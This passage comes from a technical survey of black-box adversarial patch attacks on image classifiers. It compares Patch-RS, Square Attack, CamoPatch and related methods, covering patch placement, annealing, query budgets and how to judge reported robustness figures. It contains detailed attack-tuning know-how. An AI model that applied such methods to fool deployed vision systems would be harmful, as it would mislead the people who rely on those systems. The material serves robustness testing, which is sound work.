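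A fixed schedule also does not adapt to the attack's progress. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) replaced Square Attack's schedule with a small neural network that sets the size of the next square based on the number of queries used so far and the share of recent proposals that lowered the loss. A similar network chooses the colour. They trained both networks with gradients on one CIFAR-10 classifier, then attacked other models using only scores. Compared with the hand-made schedules, this lowered accuracy under attack by up to 5.6% on CIFAR-10 models and up to 20% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models.

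These experiments used faint changes to the whole image, so they don't give a better schedule for patches, but they do cast doubt on whether the Patch-RS schedule, which Croce and colleagues took almost unchanged from Square Attack, is the best one. Yatsura and colleagues also point out that AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, runs Square Attack for 5,000 queries but places the halving points as if there were 10,000. With the same budget and starting size, torchattacks by default fits the whole schedule into the 5,000 queries, so results from the two come from slightly different attacks.

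### How much the two changes help

To measure the effect of the new start and of the single-channel changes, Croce and colleagues switched each on and off in untargeted attacks with 20 × 20 patches. They used 500 ImageNet photographs, a budget of 10,000 queries and five random seeds. The top row is Square Attack placed inside the Sparse-RS loop, and the bottom row is Patch-RS:

| Start | Single-channel changes | VGG: success rate | VGG: mean / median queries | ResNet: success rate | ResNet: mean / median queries |
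|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | No | 85.6% ± 1.1 | 2,367 / 533 | 78.5% ± 1.0 | 2,877 / 458 |
| Stripes | Yes | 85.7% ± 1.4 | 2,359 / 533 | 79.1% ± 1.1 | 2,861 / 458 |
| Squares | No | 87.1% ± 0.9 | 2,174 / 429 | 78.9% ± 1.3 | 2,820 / 438 |
| Squares | Yes | 87.8% ± 0.7 | 2,160 / 429 | 79.5% ± 1.4 | 2,808 / 438 |

On VGG, the two changes together add 2.2 percentage points. Most of this gain comes from the new start, which also cuts the median query count by about 100. On the ResNet, the two changes add only 1.0 point. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five seeds, the VGG gain is almost four times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance, but the ResNet gain is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could be.

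The single-channel changes do not affect the medians, because the search has already fooled the classifier on more than half the images before these changes begin. They raise the success rate by 0.1 to 0.7 points, which is a small effect, since one point is at most five photographs in this test. The medians and their spreads are identical with and without the changes, which suggests that both versions used the same seeds and ran identically up to that phase. If so, the comparison is more precise than the ± figures imply, but calculating how much more would require the results for each seed.

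Both gains are smaller than the difference between Square Attack's proposals and SignHunter, another rule that Croce and colleagues tried in the same loop. SignHunter flips blocks of values between their extremes on a coarse grid, then repeats this on finer grids. It succeeded on 82.6% of images with VGG and 75.3% with the ResNet, about three points below even the top row. Most of Patch-RS's strength therefore comes from what it shares with Square Attack. Someone with a working Square Attack could put it in the loop and get similar results.

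### Proposition 4.1 and the coupon collector

Croce and colleagues also prove a result about the expected number of queries for the version of Sparse-RS that changes scattered pixels. They assume a linear classifier with two classes and d input features, each 0 or 1. The attacker may flip k of them. Flipping a feature changes the loss by its weight, regardless of the other features. The best attack flips the k features with the smallest weights, because those flips lower the loss most.

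Measuring every weight separately takes about d queries. Proposition 4.1 asks for less than the best attack: k features that all belong to the m smallest weights, where m is larger than k. At each step, the search swaps one feature in its current set for one outside it and keeps the swap if the loss falls. The expected number of queries is

E[t] = (d − k) k Σ 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)), summed over i from 0 to k − 1,

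which is less than (d − k) k (ln k + 2) / (m − k).

The proof resembles the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to complete a set of coupons. The m features with the smallest weights are called good here, and the current set contains i of them. The next swap raises this number if it removes one of the k − i bad features, with probability (k − i)/k, and brings in one of the m − i good features still outside, with probability (m − i)/(d − k). The number never falls, because replacing a good feature with a bad one would raise the loss. The expected number of attempted swaps needed to gain the next good feature is 1 divided by the product of the two probabilities, and summing this from i = 0 to i = k − 1 gives the formula.

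As in the coupon collector's problem, the last few good features take longest to find. For an ImageNet photograph with d = 150,528 colour values, k = 150 (50 pixels with three channels each) and m = 1,200, the first good feature takes about 125 queries on average and the last about 21,500.

Random search takes fewer queries than measuring every weight only if m is large enough. With the same d and k, the upper bound falls below d when m exceeds about 1,200. The exact sum is somewhat lower and falls below d at about m = 960. To bring the expected number of queries down to a typical budget of 10,000, m has to be about 12,700, so the attacker must accept features from the best 8%. If the attacker needs the best 150 features, so that m = k, the search takes about 37 million queries, far more than measuring every weight. Random search is efficient here only because a good set of features is usually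 enough for an attacker.

None of this proves anything about patches. The proposition applies to a search that can pick features anywhere in the image and exchange them one at a time, but a patch has to cover a solid block, and moving it changes many pixels at once. The proposition also does not account for which features are neighbours, although grouping the changed pixels into squares produced the entire drop from 339 queries to 73 in the Square Attack experiment.

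Another reason the linear model fits patches badly is that, in a real network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others. If the classifier were linear, the tester could find the best arrangement of the eight colours for a patch at a fixed position by switching each of the 1,200 values once and keeping the switches that lower the loss. This would take 1,201 queries, including the one for the starting patch, and random squares would be unnecessary. Croce and colleagues say that their result holds approximately for modern networks in a small enough neighbourhood of the photograph, since most of these networks are piecewise linear. A patch that sets every value to 0 or 1 will usually be far outside that neighbourhood.

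Andriushchenko and colleagues give a different guarantee, which doesn't need a linear classifier. They show that, for a smooth loss with no limits on the image, random search eventually reaches points where the gradient is close to zero. The proof requires the random updates to overlap, on average, with every possible direction of change. Single-colour squares do not meet this condition. A square two pixels wide, for example, has no overlap with a checkerboard pattern, because the pattern's light and dark pixels cancel out within the square. The guarantee therefore covers only the variant in which every value moves independently, which needed 153 queries instead of 73. Even for that variant, a gradient near zero means only that small changes have stopped helping, and the classifier may still give the right label.

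## Searching for the patch's position

Patch-RS tests every change to the patch's content at its current position. If that position is poor, the search may use thousands of queries testing colours that would have fooled the classifier at another position. It therefore has to use some of its queries to move the patch.

### Why position is hard to optimize

Position alone can decide whether a patch works. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) pasted ready-made patches, unaltered, on ImageNet photographs at points on a grid of 12,544 positions. One 50 × 50 patch, designed to produce the label "plate", fooled a ResNet-50 on 39% of images when placed at random, but on 84% of images at least one position worked. When they shrank the patch to 25 × 25, the figures were 19% and 79%.

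The best-position figures benefit from thousands of tries per image. They also probably come from a small sample, because Kimhi and colleagues report 110 million forward passes, less than 1% of what their full set of images, patches and sizes would need. Even so, the gap between a random position and the best one is very large.

A 20 × 20 patch has 42,025 possible positions, so testing them all would take over four times the usual budget of 10,000 queries. The result would also hold only for the patch content used in the test. Because the patch moves in whole pixels, with no gradient to follow, Croce and colleagues consider random search well suited to placing it.

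The harder problem is that position and content depend on each other. Suppose a random mosaic gives a margin of 4.0 at position A and 3.8 at position B. The search would accept a move from A to B. If it instead stays at A and improves the colours, the margin there might fall to 1.5, while the same colours give 3.0 at B. The search would now reject B, even if colours tuned for B would have fooled the classifier. The longer the search optimizes the content at one position, the better that position scores compared with the others.

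*Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022), a study of face recognition, reports that a patch's position and content interact closely and are equally important. Its attack searches for both together.

### The Patch-RS rule

In untargeted attacks, Patch-RS uses every fifth query to test a new position. It shifts the patch horizontally and vertically by separate random numbers of pixels, each drawn uniformly between −h and h. If a shift would take the patch past the edge of the image, the patch stops at the edge.

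The limit h starts at 0.75 times the width of the image, or 168 pixels, and shrinks linearly to zero:

h = 168 × (1 − i / N),

where i is the current iteration and N the query budget. With 10,000 queries, h is 84 pixels halfway through and about 17 at query 9,000. In targeted attacks, Patch-RS tests a position only every tenth query. Croce and colleagues reason that these attacks have a larger budget and more pixels to colour, while a larger patch has fewer places to go.

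An untargeted run therefore tests at most 2,000 positions, fewer than 5% of those available to a 20 × 20 patch. Few of these tests are small adjustments to the current position. Away from the edges, the chance that a proposed position is within five pixels of the current one both horizontally and vertically is about 0.1% at the start, 0.4% halfway and 11% at query 9,000.

The linear schedule for shrinking h matters little for most images and mainly affects those that are harder to fool. On VGG, the median attack succeeds after 429 queries, when h is still about 161 pixels.

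Because the patch is stopped at the edge of the image, it often ends up there. From the centre, about 64% of first proposals put a 20 × 20 patch against an edge, and about 16% put it in a corner. Once it is in a corner, about a quarter of position proposals don't move it. A program can save these queries by drawing a new proposal whenever the position hasn't changed.

### Dividing queries between position and content

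Croce and colleagues tested five ways of dividing the queries, again with untargeted 20 × 20 patches and 10,000 queries. The results for Patch-RS were:

| Position : content updates | VGG: success rate | VGG: mean / median queries | ResNet: success rate | ResNet: mean / median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 76.8% ± 0.8 | 3,414 / 779 | 72.0% ± 0.8 | 3,655 / 731 |
| 4 : 1 | 82.4% ± 0.8 | 2,816 / 485 | 75.3% ± 0.5 | 3,248 / 443 |
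| 1 : 1 | 86.8% ± 0.8 | 2,301 / 352 | 79.6% ± 1.1 | 2,764 / 316 |
| 1 : 4 | 87.8% ± 0.7 | 2,160 / 429 | 79.5% ± 1.4 | 2,808 / 438 |
| 1 : 9 | 87.5% ± 1.6 | 2,261 / 542 | 78.4% ± 0.6 | 2,961 / 533 |

Success drops most when the search updates the position too often. With nine position updates for every content update, the search can make only about 1,000 changes to a patch of 400 pixels, and its success rate on VGG is 11 points lower than with the standard 1:4 split.

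The choice between 1 : 1 and 1 : 4 is less clear. The even split lowers the median query count by 77 on VGG and 122 on the ResNet. The 1 : 4 split fools one percentage point more images on VGG, but on the ResNet the even split is at least as good on all three measures. A likely explanation is that many images are easy to fool once the patch reaches a good position, while the difficult ones need more work on the colours. A tester who mainly wants a low median query count has good reason to try the even split.

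The best ratio also depends on how the search changes the patch's content. When the same loop used the Square Attack proposals, success on VGG fell from 85.6% at 1 : 4 to 71.4% at 9 : 1, a larger drop than for Patch-RS. SignHunter did about equally well at 1 : 1 and 1 : 4. The experiment did not include targeted attacks, so the 1 : 9 split that Patch-RS uses for them rests on the argument about budget and patch size.

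Every run moved the patch, so the table doesn't show how much the position search improves on a fixed position. Even with the 1 : 9 split, the search tests up to 1,000 positions, which may be enough to get most of the benefit.

### Accepting a worse position: simulated annealing

Patch-RS never moves to a worse position, so it can get stuck at A in the example above. Simulated annealing allows some worse moves, many at first and fewer later. Williams and Li (2023), in *CamoPatch*, use it to position a patch made of semi-transparent circles. Every fifth query tests a position drawn uniformly from the whole image, however late in the run. If the loss falls, the search moves the patch. If the loss rises by d, it still moves the patch with probability

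exp(−d / (t / k)),

where k is the current iteration and t is a constant, set to 300. The quantity t / k is called the temperature. Fawzi and Frossard's Metropolis rule, by contrast, did not become stricter over time.

The probabilities for t = 300 are:

| Rise in the loss | Iteration 100 | Iteration 1,000 | Iteration 5,000 | Iteration 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 72% | 19% | 4% |
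| 1 | 72% | 4% | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |
| 5 | 19% | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |

Early in the run, the search can move the patch away from a position that suits its current colours and try to adapt them to another. By iteration 5,000, the chance of accepting a move that raises the loss by 1 is about one in 17 million, and the method behaves almost like ordinary random search. Williams and Li call the temperature schedule exponentially decreasing, but their formula divides by the iteration number k, so doubling k halves the temperature. A program that implemented an exponential schedule would therefore run a different search from theirs.

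The right value for the constant t also depends on the units of the loss. A rise of 1 is ordinary in a margin computed from logits or log-probabilities. A margin computed from raw probabilities can never exceed 1, so typical rises are much smaller and the same t would accept bad moves for much longer. A tester who switches to raw probabilities has to choose t again.

Annealing can abandon a good patch, so the program should store the best one separately and record the first query that fools the classifier. Under the rule Williams and Li describe, the search can replace a patch that already works with one that doesn't. When the current and new positions both fool the classifier, the search keeps the one where the patch looks more like the image beneath it.

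Williams and Li tested the annealing by running CamoPatch with and without it on 1,000 images per classifier, with untargeted 40 × 40 patches, 10,000 queries and ten random seeds. Without annealing, the search still drew positions from the whole image but accepted only improvements. Annealing made almost no difference on two ordinary networks. The success rate was 90.3% with it and 90.0% without it on VGG-16, and 90.0% either way on ResNet-50. On two adversarially trained networks, which were trained on deliberately altered images, annealing raised the success rate from 83.0% to 87.0% for a WideResNet-50-2 and from 90.0% to 94.0% for a ResNet-50. Williams and Li mark both gains as statistically significant.

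One possible reason is that the adversarially trained networks have fewer vulnerable positions, so a search that gets stuck is less likely to be at a good one. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, compare annealing with Patch-RS's shrinking shifts, or use solid-colour patches. It also gives no query counts for a first success, because every attack used its whole budget to make the patch less visible. The experiment is weak support for adding annealing to Patch-RS when attacking an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

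The choice of t had little effect. On VGG-16, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 9.6% with t = 300 and 10.8% with t = 100. The division of queries had a larger effect. Accuracy rose to 12.9% when CamoPatch made one content update per position update instead of four. This even split weakened the attack by about three percentage points, compared with one for Patch-RS on VGG.

### Choosing positions with outside information

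A tester can also choose the position before optimizing the content. Kimhi and colleagues used a segmentation network, which estimates which pixels belong to an object, and placed the patch where it covered the most object pixels. This requires no queries to the classifier. With the 50 × 50 "plate" patch, this placement raised the success rate on the ResNet-50 from 39% at random positions to 46%. The best positions reached 84%, so on many images the method missed a position that would have worked.

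*InfraQR* (2026), an attack on vision-language models that read infrared images, uses a substitute model to test a plain grey patch at different positions, then fixes the best position before optimizing the patch's content. The grey patch shows where covering the image does the most harm, but a patch with optimized colours might do more harm elsewhere.

An attack can also learn which positions are promising as it runs. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, do this against object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. Their attack scores each candidate position by features such as its distance from an object and the local texture, and learns which features go with a larger drop in confidence. Removing the features hardly changed the success rate, which went from 77.5% to 78.9% on one detector,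 89.7% to 89.6% on another and 59.1% to 61.3% on a third. However, the median number of queries on the second detector rose from 177 to 353. The attack also enlarges the patch whenever progress stalls, which may hide the effect of a poor position on the success rate.

Some recent attacks have no separate step for choosing a position. In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) paint bars on the image, choosing each bar's position and angle together, uniformly at random. They choose both again when they replace a bar, so they never move detailed content to a position it doesn't suit.

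### Telling whether position is the bottleneck

A log of accepted moves is not enough to explain why an attack failed. If the patch stops moving after 300 queries and the attack has not succeeded, the patch may be stuck in a poor position, or it may be in a good position with poor colours.

A model's owner can use gradients to test whether a random search failed because of the patch's position or its colours. The owner takes an image on which the search failed, keeps the patch where the search left it, and optimizes only the colours with gradients. If this fools the classifier, the position was good enough and the score-only search failed to find the right colours. If it doesn't, but a gradient attack succeeds from another position, the position was probably the problem.

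Without gradients, the tester can run the content search at several fixed positions on each surviving image, at least twice per position with different random seeds. If the final loss varies much more between positions than between seeds at the same position, the position is limiting the attack. Five positions with two seeds each take up to 100,000 queries per image, so this is practical only for a sample of the images.

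A control run with a fixed position can test whether moving the patch is a good use of queries. The tester draws one random position per image, keeps it for the whole run, and uses all 10,000 queries to change the patch's content. Ordinary Patch-RS makes only about 8,000 content changes because it uses the other queries to test positions. If Patch-RS still succeeds more often than the control, those position tests help more than the extra content changes would. A second control with 8,000 content changes would show how much movement adds when both methods make the same number of content changes.

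Rao, Stutz and Schiele introduced LOAP in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020), where they ran a similar comparison with gradient attacks on small images. They used 8 × 8 patches and kept them out of the centre of the image. On a network trained normally on German traffic signs, robust error was 12.5% with a patch near the top-left corner, 95.4% with random positions, and 98.8% when the patch was moved during the attack. On CIFAR-10, all three methods gave a robust error of at least 99.9% on a normally trained network.

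A tester who placed the patch only in the corner would have thought the traffic-sign network was fairly robust, so a control run should use random positions. But the 95.4% figure also includes some position search, because Rao and colleagues ran each attack 33 times per image and counted it as successful if any run succeeded. Each run with random placement started at a new position. A control that keeps one position per image would probably succeed less often.

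Repeated starts may give some of the same benefit as moving the patch. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against randomly placed patches, moving the patch raised robust error from 16.8% to 25.7% when each attack had three starts. With 33 starts and more steps per start, moving the patch raised it only from 60.9% to 63.3%. In both comparisons, the moving attack had the advantage of extra passes through the network. A control with an equal query budget would remove that advantage.

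The control and the full search should use the same images, so that the tester can count the images on which only one of them fools the model. Two runs of the same search will also differ on some images, so the tester should repeat the full search with another seed to see how much difference to expect from chance alone.

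## How patch size, attack goal and model change the number of queries

Even with a good search method, the number of queries varies widely with patch size, attack goal and model. The usual reference measurements come from Croce and colleagues (2022), who attacked two convolutional networks, a VGG-16 with batch normalization and a ResNet-50, using 500 ImageNet photographs and fitting a separate patch to each. Untargeted attacks used 20 × 20 patches with a limit of 10,000 queries. Targeted attacks used 40 × 40 patches with a limit of 50,000 queries and a random target label for each photograph.

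| Goal | Attack | VGG: success rate | VGG: mean / median queries | ResNet: success rate | ResNet: mean / median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Patch-RS | 87.8% | 2,160 / 429 | 79.5% | 2,808 / 438 |
| Untargeted | Score-only LOAP | 55.1% | 5,879 / 7,230 | 40.6% | 6,870 / 10,000 |
| Untargeted | TPA | 46.1% | 6,085 / 8,080 | 49.0% | 5,722 / 5,280 |
| Untargeted | LOAP with true gradients | 98.3% | – | 82.2% | – |
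| Targeted | Patch-RS | 72.7% | 22,912 / 14,407 | 55.6% | 30,290 / 34,775 |
| Targeted | Score-only LOAP | 23.9% | 44,134 / 50,000 | 18.4% | 45,370 / 50,000 |
| Targeted | TPA | 5.1% | 29,934 / 34,000 | 6.0% | 31,690 / 34,667 |
| Targeted | LOAP with true gradients | 99.4% | – | 94.8% | – |

TPA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices according to the rewards it receives, and builds its patches from a ready-made dictionary. Patch-RS beat both TPA and score-only LOAP by at least 30 percentage points in every setting. The comparison is a little unfair to TPA, because its designers mostly used several patches per image.

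TPA also stops early when it makes no progress, which distorts its query counts. In the targeted attacks on VGG, it averaged 29,934 queries against score-only LOAP's 44,134, mainly because it stopped sooner, and it succeeded on only 5.1% of the photographs.

Working without gradients weakens an attack most when the attacker must make the model output a chosen label. Patch-RS is 26.7 points behind the gradient attack on VGG and 39.2 points behind on the ResNet in the targeted tests, but at most 10.5 points behind in the untargeted tests.

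### Why the mean is so far above the median

Patch-RS fooled VGG on half of the photographs within 429 queries, yet its mean was 2,160. Much of the difference comes from the failures. The attack failed on 12.2% of the photographs, and each failure counts as 10,000 queries, so together they add 1,220 to the mean. Subtracting this and dividing by the success rate gives the mean for the successful attacks alone:

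(2,160 − 0.122 × 10,000) / 0.878 ≈ 1,070

This is still more than twice the median, so some of the successes must have been slow. Successes contribute 940 queries to the overall mean. The faster half of the photographs can account for at most 0.5 × 429, or about 215. The other successes, 37.8% of the photographs, therefore account for at least 725, an average of 1,900 or more queries each. Roughly half the photographs need few queries, three in eight need a couple of thousand, and the attack fails on the remaining one in eight.

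The same calculation for the ResNet gives about 950 queries per successful attack, slightly fewer than for VGG. But Patch-RS failed much more often on the ResNet, so this number alone doesn't show which model is easier to fool.

The median has a different weakness, in that it is unstable when the success rate is close to one half. In the targeted attacks on the ResNet, Patch-RS succeeded on 55.6% of photographs with a median of 34,775 queries. The same loop with Square Attack's proposals succeeded on 53.7%, with a median of 40,122. With SignHunter's proposals the success rate was 48.6%, so the median was the full 50,000. A seven-point drop in success thus raised the median by about 15,000 queries. A tester with results in this range could also report the number of queries needed to fool the model on a quarter of the photographs, which is much steadier.

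### Doubling the area of the patch

The 2022 figures can't isolate the effect of patch size, because the targeted attacks had a larger patch, a larger budget and a harder goal all at once. Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, provide a cleaner comparison. They ran Patch-RS as a baseline for their own attack with patches covering 1% and 2% of the image, or about 22 × 22 and 32 × 32 pixels. Besides two convolutional networks they used ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with tiles of 16 × 16 pixels. These are their success rates for Patch-RS, as Gupta and colleagues reprint them:

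| Model | Goal | 1% patch, 5,000 queries | 1% patch, 10,000 queries | 2% patch, 5,000 queries | 2% patch, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 82.4% | 88.2% | 89.8% | 93.6% |
| VGG-16 | Untargeted | 88.6% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 94.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Untargeted | 80.2% | 86.2% | 87.4% | 91.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Targeted | 7.6% | 10.8% | 12.2% | 20.0% |
| VGG-16 | Targeted | 10.8% | 16.6% | 15.6% | 30.8% |
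| ViT-B/16 | Targeted | 6.2% | 9.2% | 10.6% | 17.8% |

With a limit of 10,000 queries, doubling the patch's area raised untargeted success on ResNet-50 from 88.2% to 93.6%, nearly halving the failure rate, and lowered the mean number of queries from 1,990 to 1,408. Targeted success almost doubled on all three models.

Doubling the patch area helped about as much as doubling the query budget. A 2% patch with 5,000 queries did better than a 1% patch with 10,000 in five of the six rows, by 0.4 to 1.6 points, and slightly worse in the sixth.

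Larger patches seem to take fewer queries to find in practice, even though the number of colour values to search rises from about 1,500 to 3,000. A larger patch can contain the smaller one and copy the photograph everywhere else, so the best large patch is always at least as good as the best small one. Patch-RS has no such guarantee because it paints only in eight extreme colours and so can't copy the photograph. A larger patch can also cover more of the object.

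A larger patch raises the success rate, but by how much is less certain. When Gupta and colleagues reran Patch-RS on ResNet-50 with the original code and 10,000 queries, success rose about 9 points, from 83.3% with a 1% patch to 92.4% with a 2% patch. Yang and colleagues found a gain of 5 points.

The figures from *IMPACT* also show how much the mean number of queries depends on the budget. On ResNet-50 with 1% patches, doubling the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised the success rate from 82.4% to 88.2%, but it also raised the mean from 1,360 queries to 1,990. Each remaining failure now counted as 10,000 queries instead of 5,000.

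Area matters less than where the pixels are. Croce and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks that could change pixels anywhere in the image:

| Pixels changed | VGG: success rate | VGG: mean / median queries | ResNet: success rate | ResNet: mean / median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, scattered | 97.6% | 737 / 88 | 94.6% | 1,176 / 150 |
| 150, scattered | 100% | 171 / 25 | 100% | 359 / 49 |
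| 400, in a 20 × 20 square | 87.8% | 2,160 / 429 | 79.5% | 2,808 / 438 |

Tripling the number of scattered pixels cut the median number of queries to about a third. But 50 scattered pixels did better than a square with eight times as many pixels. Keeping the pixels together makes the attack much harder, so the result for scattered pixels is a poor estimate of the queries needed for a patch with the same area.

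### Why a chosen label costs so much more

In the reference measurements, targeted attacks succeeded less often than untargeted ones even with four times the patch area and five times the queries, so the gap in success rates understates how much harder the targeted goal is. With the same 2% patch and 10,000 queries on ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues found success rates of 93.6% for any wrong label and 20.0% for a chosen one.

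Scattered-pixel attacks nearly always succeed with either goal, so their query counts can be compared. With 150 pixels, the median on VGG was 25 queries for an untargeted attack and 4,914 for a targeted one, almost 200 times as many. On the ResNet, the medians were 49 and 6,960, a factor of about 140. The targeted runs also had a budget of 100,000 queries instead of 10,000 and began with smaller changes, but these differences probably explain only a small part of the gap.

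Untargeted attacks need fewer queries than targeted ones partly because any of 999 wrong labels will do. If the model's confidence in one wrong label stops rising, the search can switch to another. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so a photograph of a whippet usually has similar classes it could be mistaken for, whereas a randomly chosen target may be an unrelated object, such as a waffle iron.

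An untargeted attack can also succeed by covering the features that identify the object. The correct label then loses probability and another label may rank first, as happened with Fawzi and Frossard's blacked-out faces. Covering the object is rarely enough for a targeted attack, because the patch itself has to look like the target class to the network, which requires much more exact colouring.

The gradient attack showed that a 40 × 40 patch that produces the target label nearly always exists, but the random search often runs out of queries before finding it. In the *IMPACT* results, going from 5,000 to 10,000 queries multiplied the targeted success rate by 1.4 to 2.0, depending on the model and patch size, while the untargeted rate rose by at most 6 percentage points. A targeted success rate of 10% or 20% after 10,000 queries is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, because the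 rate was still climbing quickly when the search stopped.

The choice of target probably also matters a great deal. Croce and colleagues chose targets uniformly at random from the wrong labels. An attacker who accepts the model's second choice has a much easier task, close to an untargeted attack. Model owners who worry about one particular error, such as a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign, would learn more from testing that pair than from an average over random targets.

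### Are transformers harder to fool than convolutional networks?

In the *IMPACT* results, success rates at 10,000 queries are only about two points lower on the transformer ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 in every comparison. With 500 photographs, a rate near 88% has a margin of error of about three points, so this gap could easily be chance. Success rates on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which are both convolutional, differ by up to 11 points.

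Williams and Li found the same order when they ran untargeted Patch-RS with 40 × 40 patches and 10,000 queries on 1,000 photographs per model. The attack succeeded on 93.2% of photographs with VGG-16, 84.1% with ResNet-50 and 81.0% with ViT-B/16. Again, the gap between the two convolutional networks was larger than the gap between ResNet-50 and the transformer. The ResNet-50 figure is lower than the one from *IMPACT*, despite the larger patch, so combining the two sets of results into one curve would be a mistake (see "How to judge a reported query count").

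The ResNet was harder to fool than VGG with square patches, but Croce and colleagues found it easier to fool with thin frames around the edge of the photograph. With a frame two pixels wide and 10,000 queries, untargeted attacks succeeded on 94.0% of photographs with the ResNet and 90.2% with VGG. With a frame three pixels wide and 50,000 queries, targeted attacks succeeded on 88.0% with the ResNet and 65.7% with VGG.

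Query counts give a less reassuring picture of how alike the models are. In their rerun of untargeted Patch-RS with 10,000 queries, Gupta and colleagues added DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, and DeiT-B, another transformer. The columns for successful attacks come from subtracting the failures, as above:

| Model | Kind | 1% patch: success rate | 1% patch: mean queries, all / successes only | 2% patch: success rate | 2% patch: mean queries, all / successes only |
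|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 83.3% | 2,406 / 880 | 92.4% | 1,557 / 870 |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 88.9% | 1,991 / 990 | 96.5% | 1,387 / 1,070 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 82.1% | 3,589 / 2,190 | 94.3% | 2,915 / 2,490 |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 83.1% | 4,107 / 2,900 | 95.6% | 3,607 / 3,320 |

After 10,000 queries, the success rates here are about the same for the transformers as for the other models, but a successful attack on a transformer takes two to four times as many queries. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries would probably do clearly worse against the transformers, though we can't confirm that from the mean query counts alone.

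The *IMPACT* figures do not show the same slowdown. For ViT-B/16 with a 2% patch, the mean is 1,524 queries, about half of what Gupta and colleagues measured, although the success rates differ by less than three points. Numerical precision may be one cause. Gupta and colleagues ran their models in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A logit near 10 can then change only in steps of about 0.06, so the search would miss some small improvements. But this applied to the convolutional networks as well, and there is no evidence that it slowed the attacks on transformers more.

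A real slowdown on transformers is plausible because the argument for square-shaped changes depends on convolutional filters. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) reports that Square Attack, when making faint changes to the whole image, needed a median of 31 queries on the convolutional network Inception-v3 and 102 on a vision transformer. The paper's explanation is that the attack starts with a pattern of stripes designed for convolutional networks. The means were almost equal, at 221 and 204, which suggests that the attack lacked very quick successes on the transformer but also had fewer very slow ones.

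Patch-RS starts with a mosaic instead of stripes, so that explanation does not directly apply to it, although its later changes are still squares. A tester could find out whether the starting pattern or the shape of the later changes is responsible by running Patch-RS on a transformer and varying each separately.

The slowdown also seems to depend on the kind of patch. Gupta and colleagues used thin bars instead of a square, covering a nominal 2% of the image, and needed a mean of 592 queries on DeiT-B and 796 on ResNet-50, so the transformer was easier to attack. The bars also succeeded on more than 98% of photographs against each of two newer models, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and the transformer Swin-B (see "Patches in several pieces: irregular shapes and strokes"). They did not run Patch-RS on either of these, and the results for older networks are a poor guide to how many queries a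 square patch would need on them.

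## Patches built from circles or watermarks to be less visible

A Patch-RS patch is a jumble of eight extreme colours, including pure red, green and blue, so it is easy to notice and can hardly match the colours of the area it covers. CamoPatch instead builds the patch from semi-transparent circles, which can take any colour, and searches over the numbers that define them. *Adv-watermark* (Jia, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses an ordinary logo or line of text and searches only for its position and opacity.

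### Describing a patch with 700 numbers

CamoPatch draws a 40 × 40 patch by laying 100 circles over a black square. Each circle is defined by seven numbers: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. All of them lie between 0 and 1 and start at random values. The search therefore adjusts 700 numbers, instead of the 4,800 it would need to set each pixel's colour directly.

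CamoPatch's smaller number of values doesn't by itself make the search easier. Patch-RS also avoids searching the full space, because it allows each of its 4,800 values only two settings, while each of CamoPatch's 700 can vary continuously. The effect of a single change probably matters more. When Patch-RS paints a square, it overwrites the pixels underneath and can't later move or recolour the square as a unit. CamoPatch keeps a list of its circles, so it can shift one by a pixel or tint it slightly and redraw the patch, which adjusts many pixels slightly at once.

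A patch built from circles loses fine detail. With one circle for every 16 pixels, it can imitate a stretch of sky much better than fur or gravel.

The idea of building patches from shapes comes from computer art, where programs approximate a picture with overlapping shapes. An earlier attack, *Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022), used such shapes to make faint changes to whole CIFAR-10 images. It described a rectangle with eight numbers and a triangle with ten, and a circle needs fewer than either. *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods* (Williams, Schrouff and Goetz, 2025) later used circles to attack methods that explain a network's predictions, again because circles leave fewer numbers to tune than pixels do.

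### Fool the classifier, then blend in

CamoPatch changes the circles with a (1+1) evolution strategy. It makes each child by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the properties of the parent's circles, then redraws the patch and queries the classifier. Four of every five queries test these changes, and the fifth tests a new position using simulated annealing (see "Searching for the patch's position").

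The goal is no longer just a low loss. Williams and Li pose the problem as

minimize ‖x_R − P‖₂ subject to L < 0,

where x_R is the part of the photograph under the patch, P is the patch's content and L is the margin loss. The search has to fool the classifier, and among the patches that do, it prefers the one closest to the original pixels. While neither parent nor child fools the classifier, the one with the lower margin survives. If only one of them fools it, that one survives. If both do, the search ignores the margin and keeps the patch with the smaller distance.

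Here are five decisions with invented numbers:

| Parent: margin / distance | Child: margin / distance | Survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.80 / 0.40 | 1.50 / 0.45 | Child: lower margin |
| 0.20 / 0.38 | −0.10 / 0.41 | Child: fools the classifier |
| −0.10 / 0.41 | −0.90 / 0.43 | Parent: closer to the photograph |
| −0.10 / 0.41 | −0.02 / 0.37 | Child: closer to the photograph |
| −0.02 / 0.37 | 0.05 / 0.30 | Parent: the child no longer fools the classifier |

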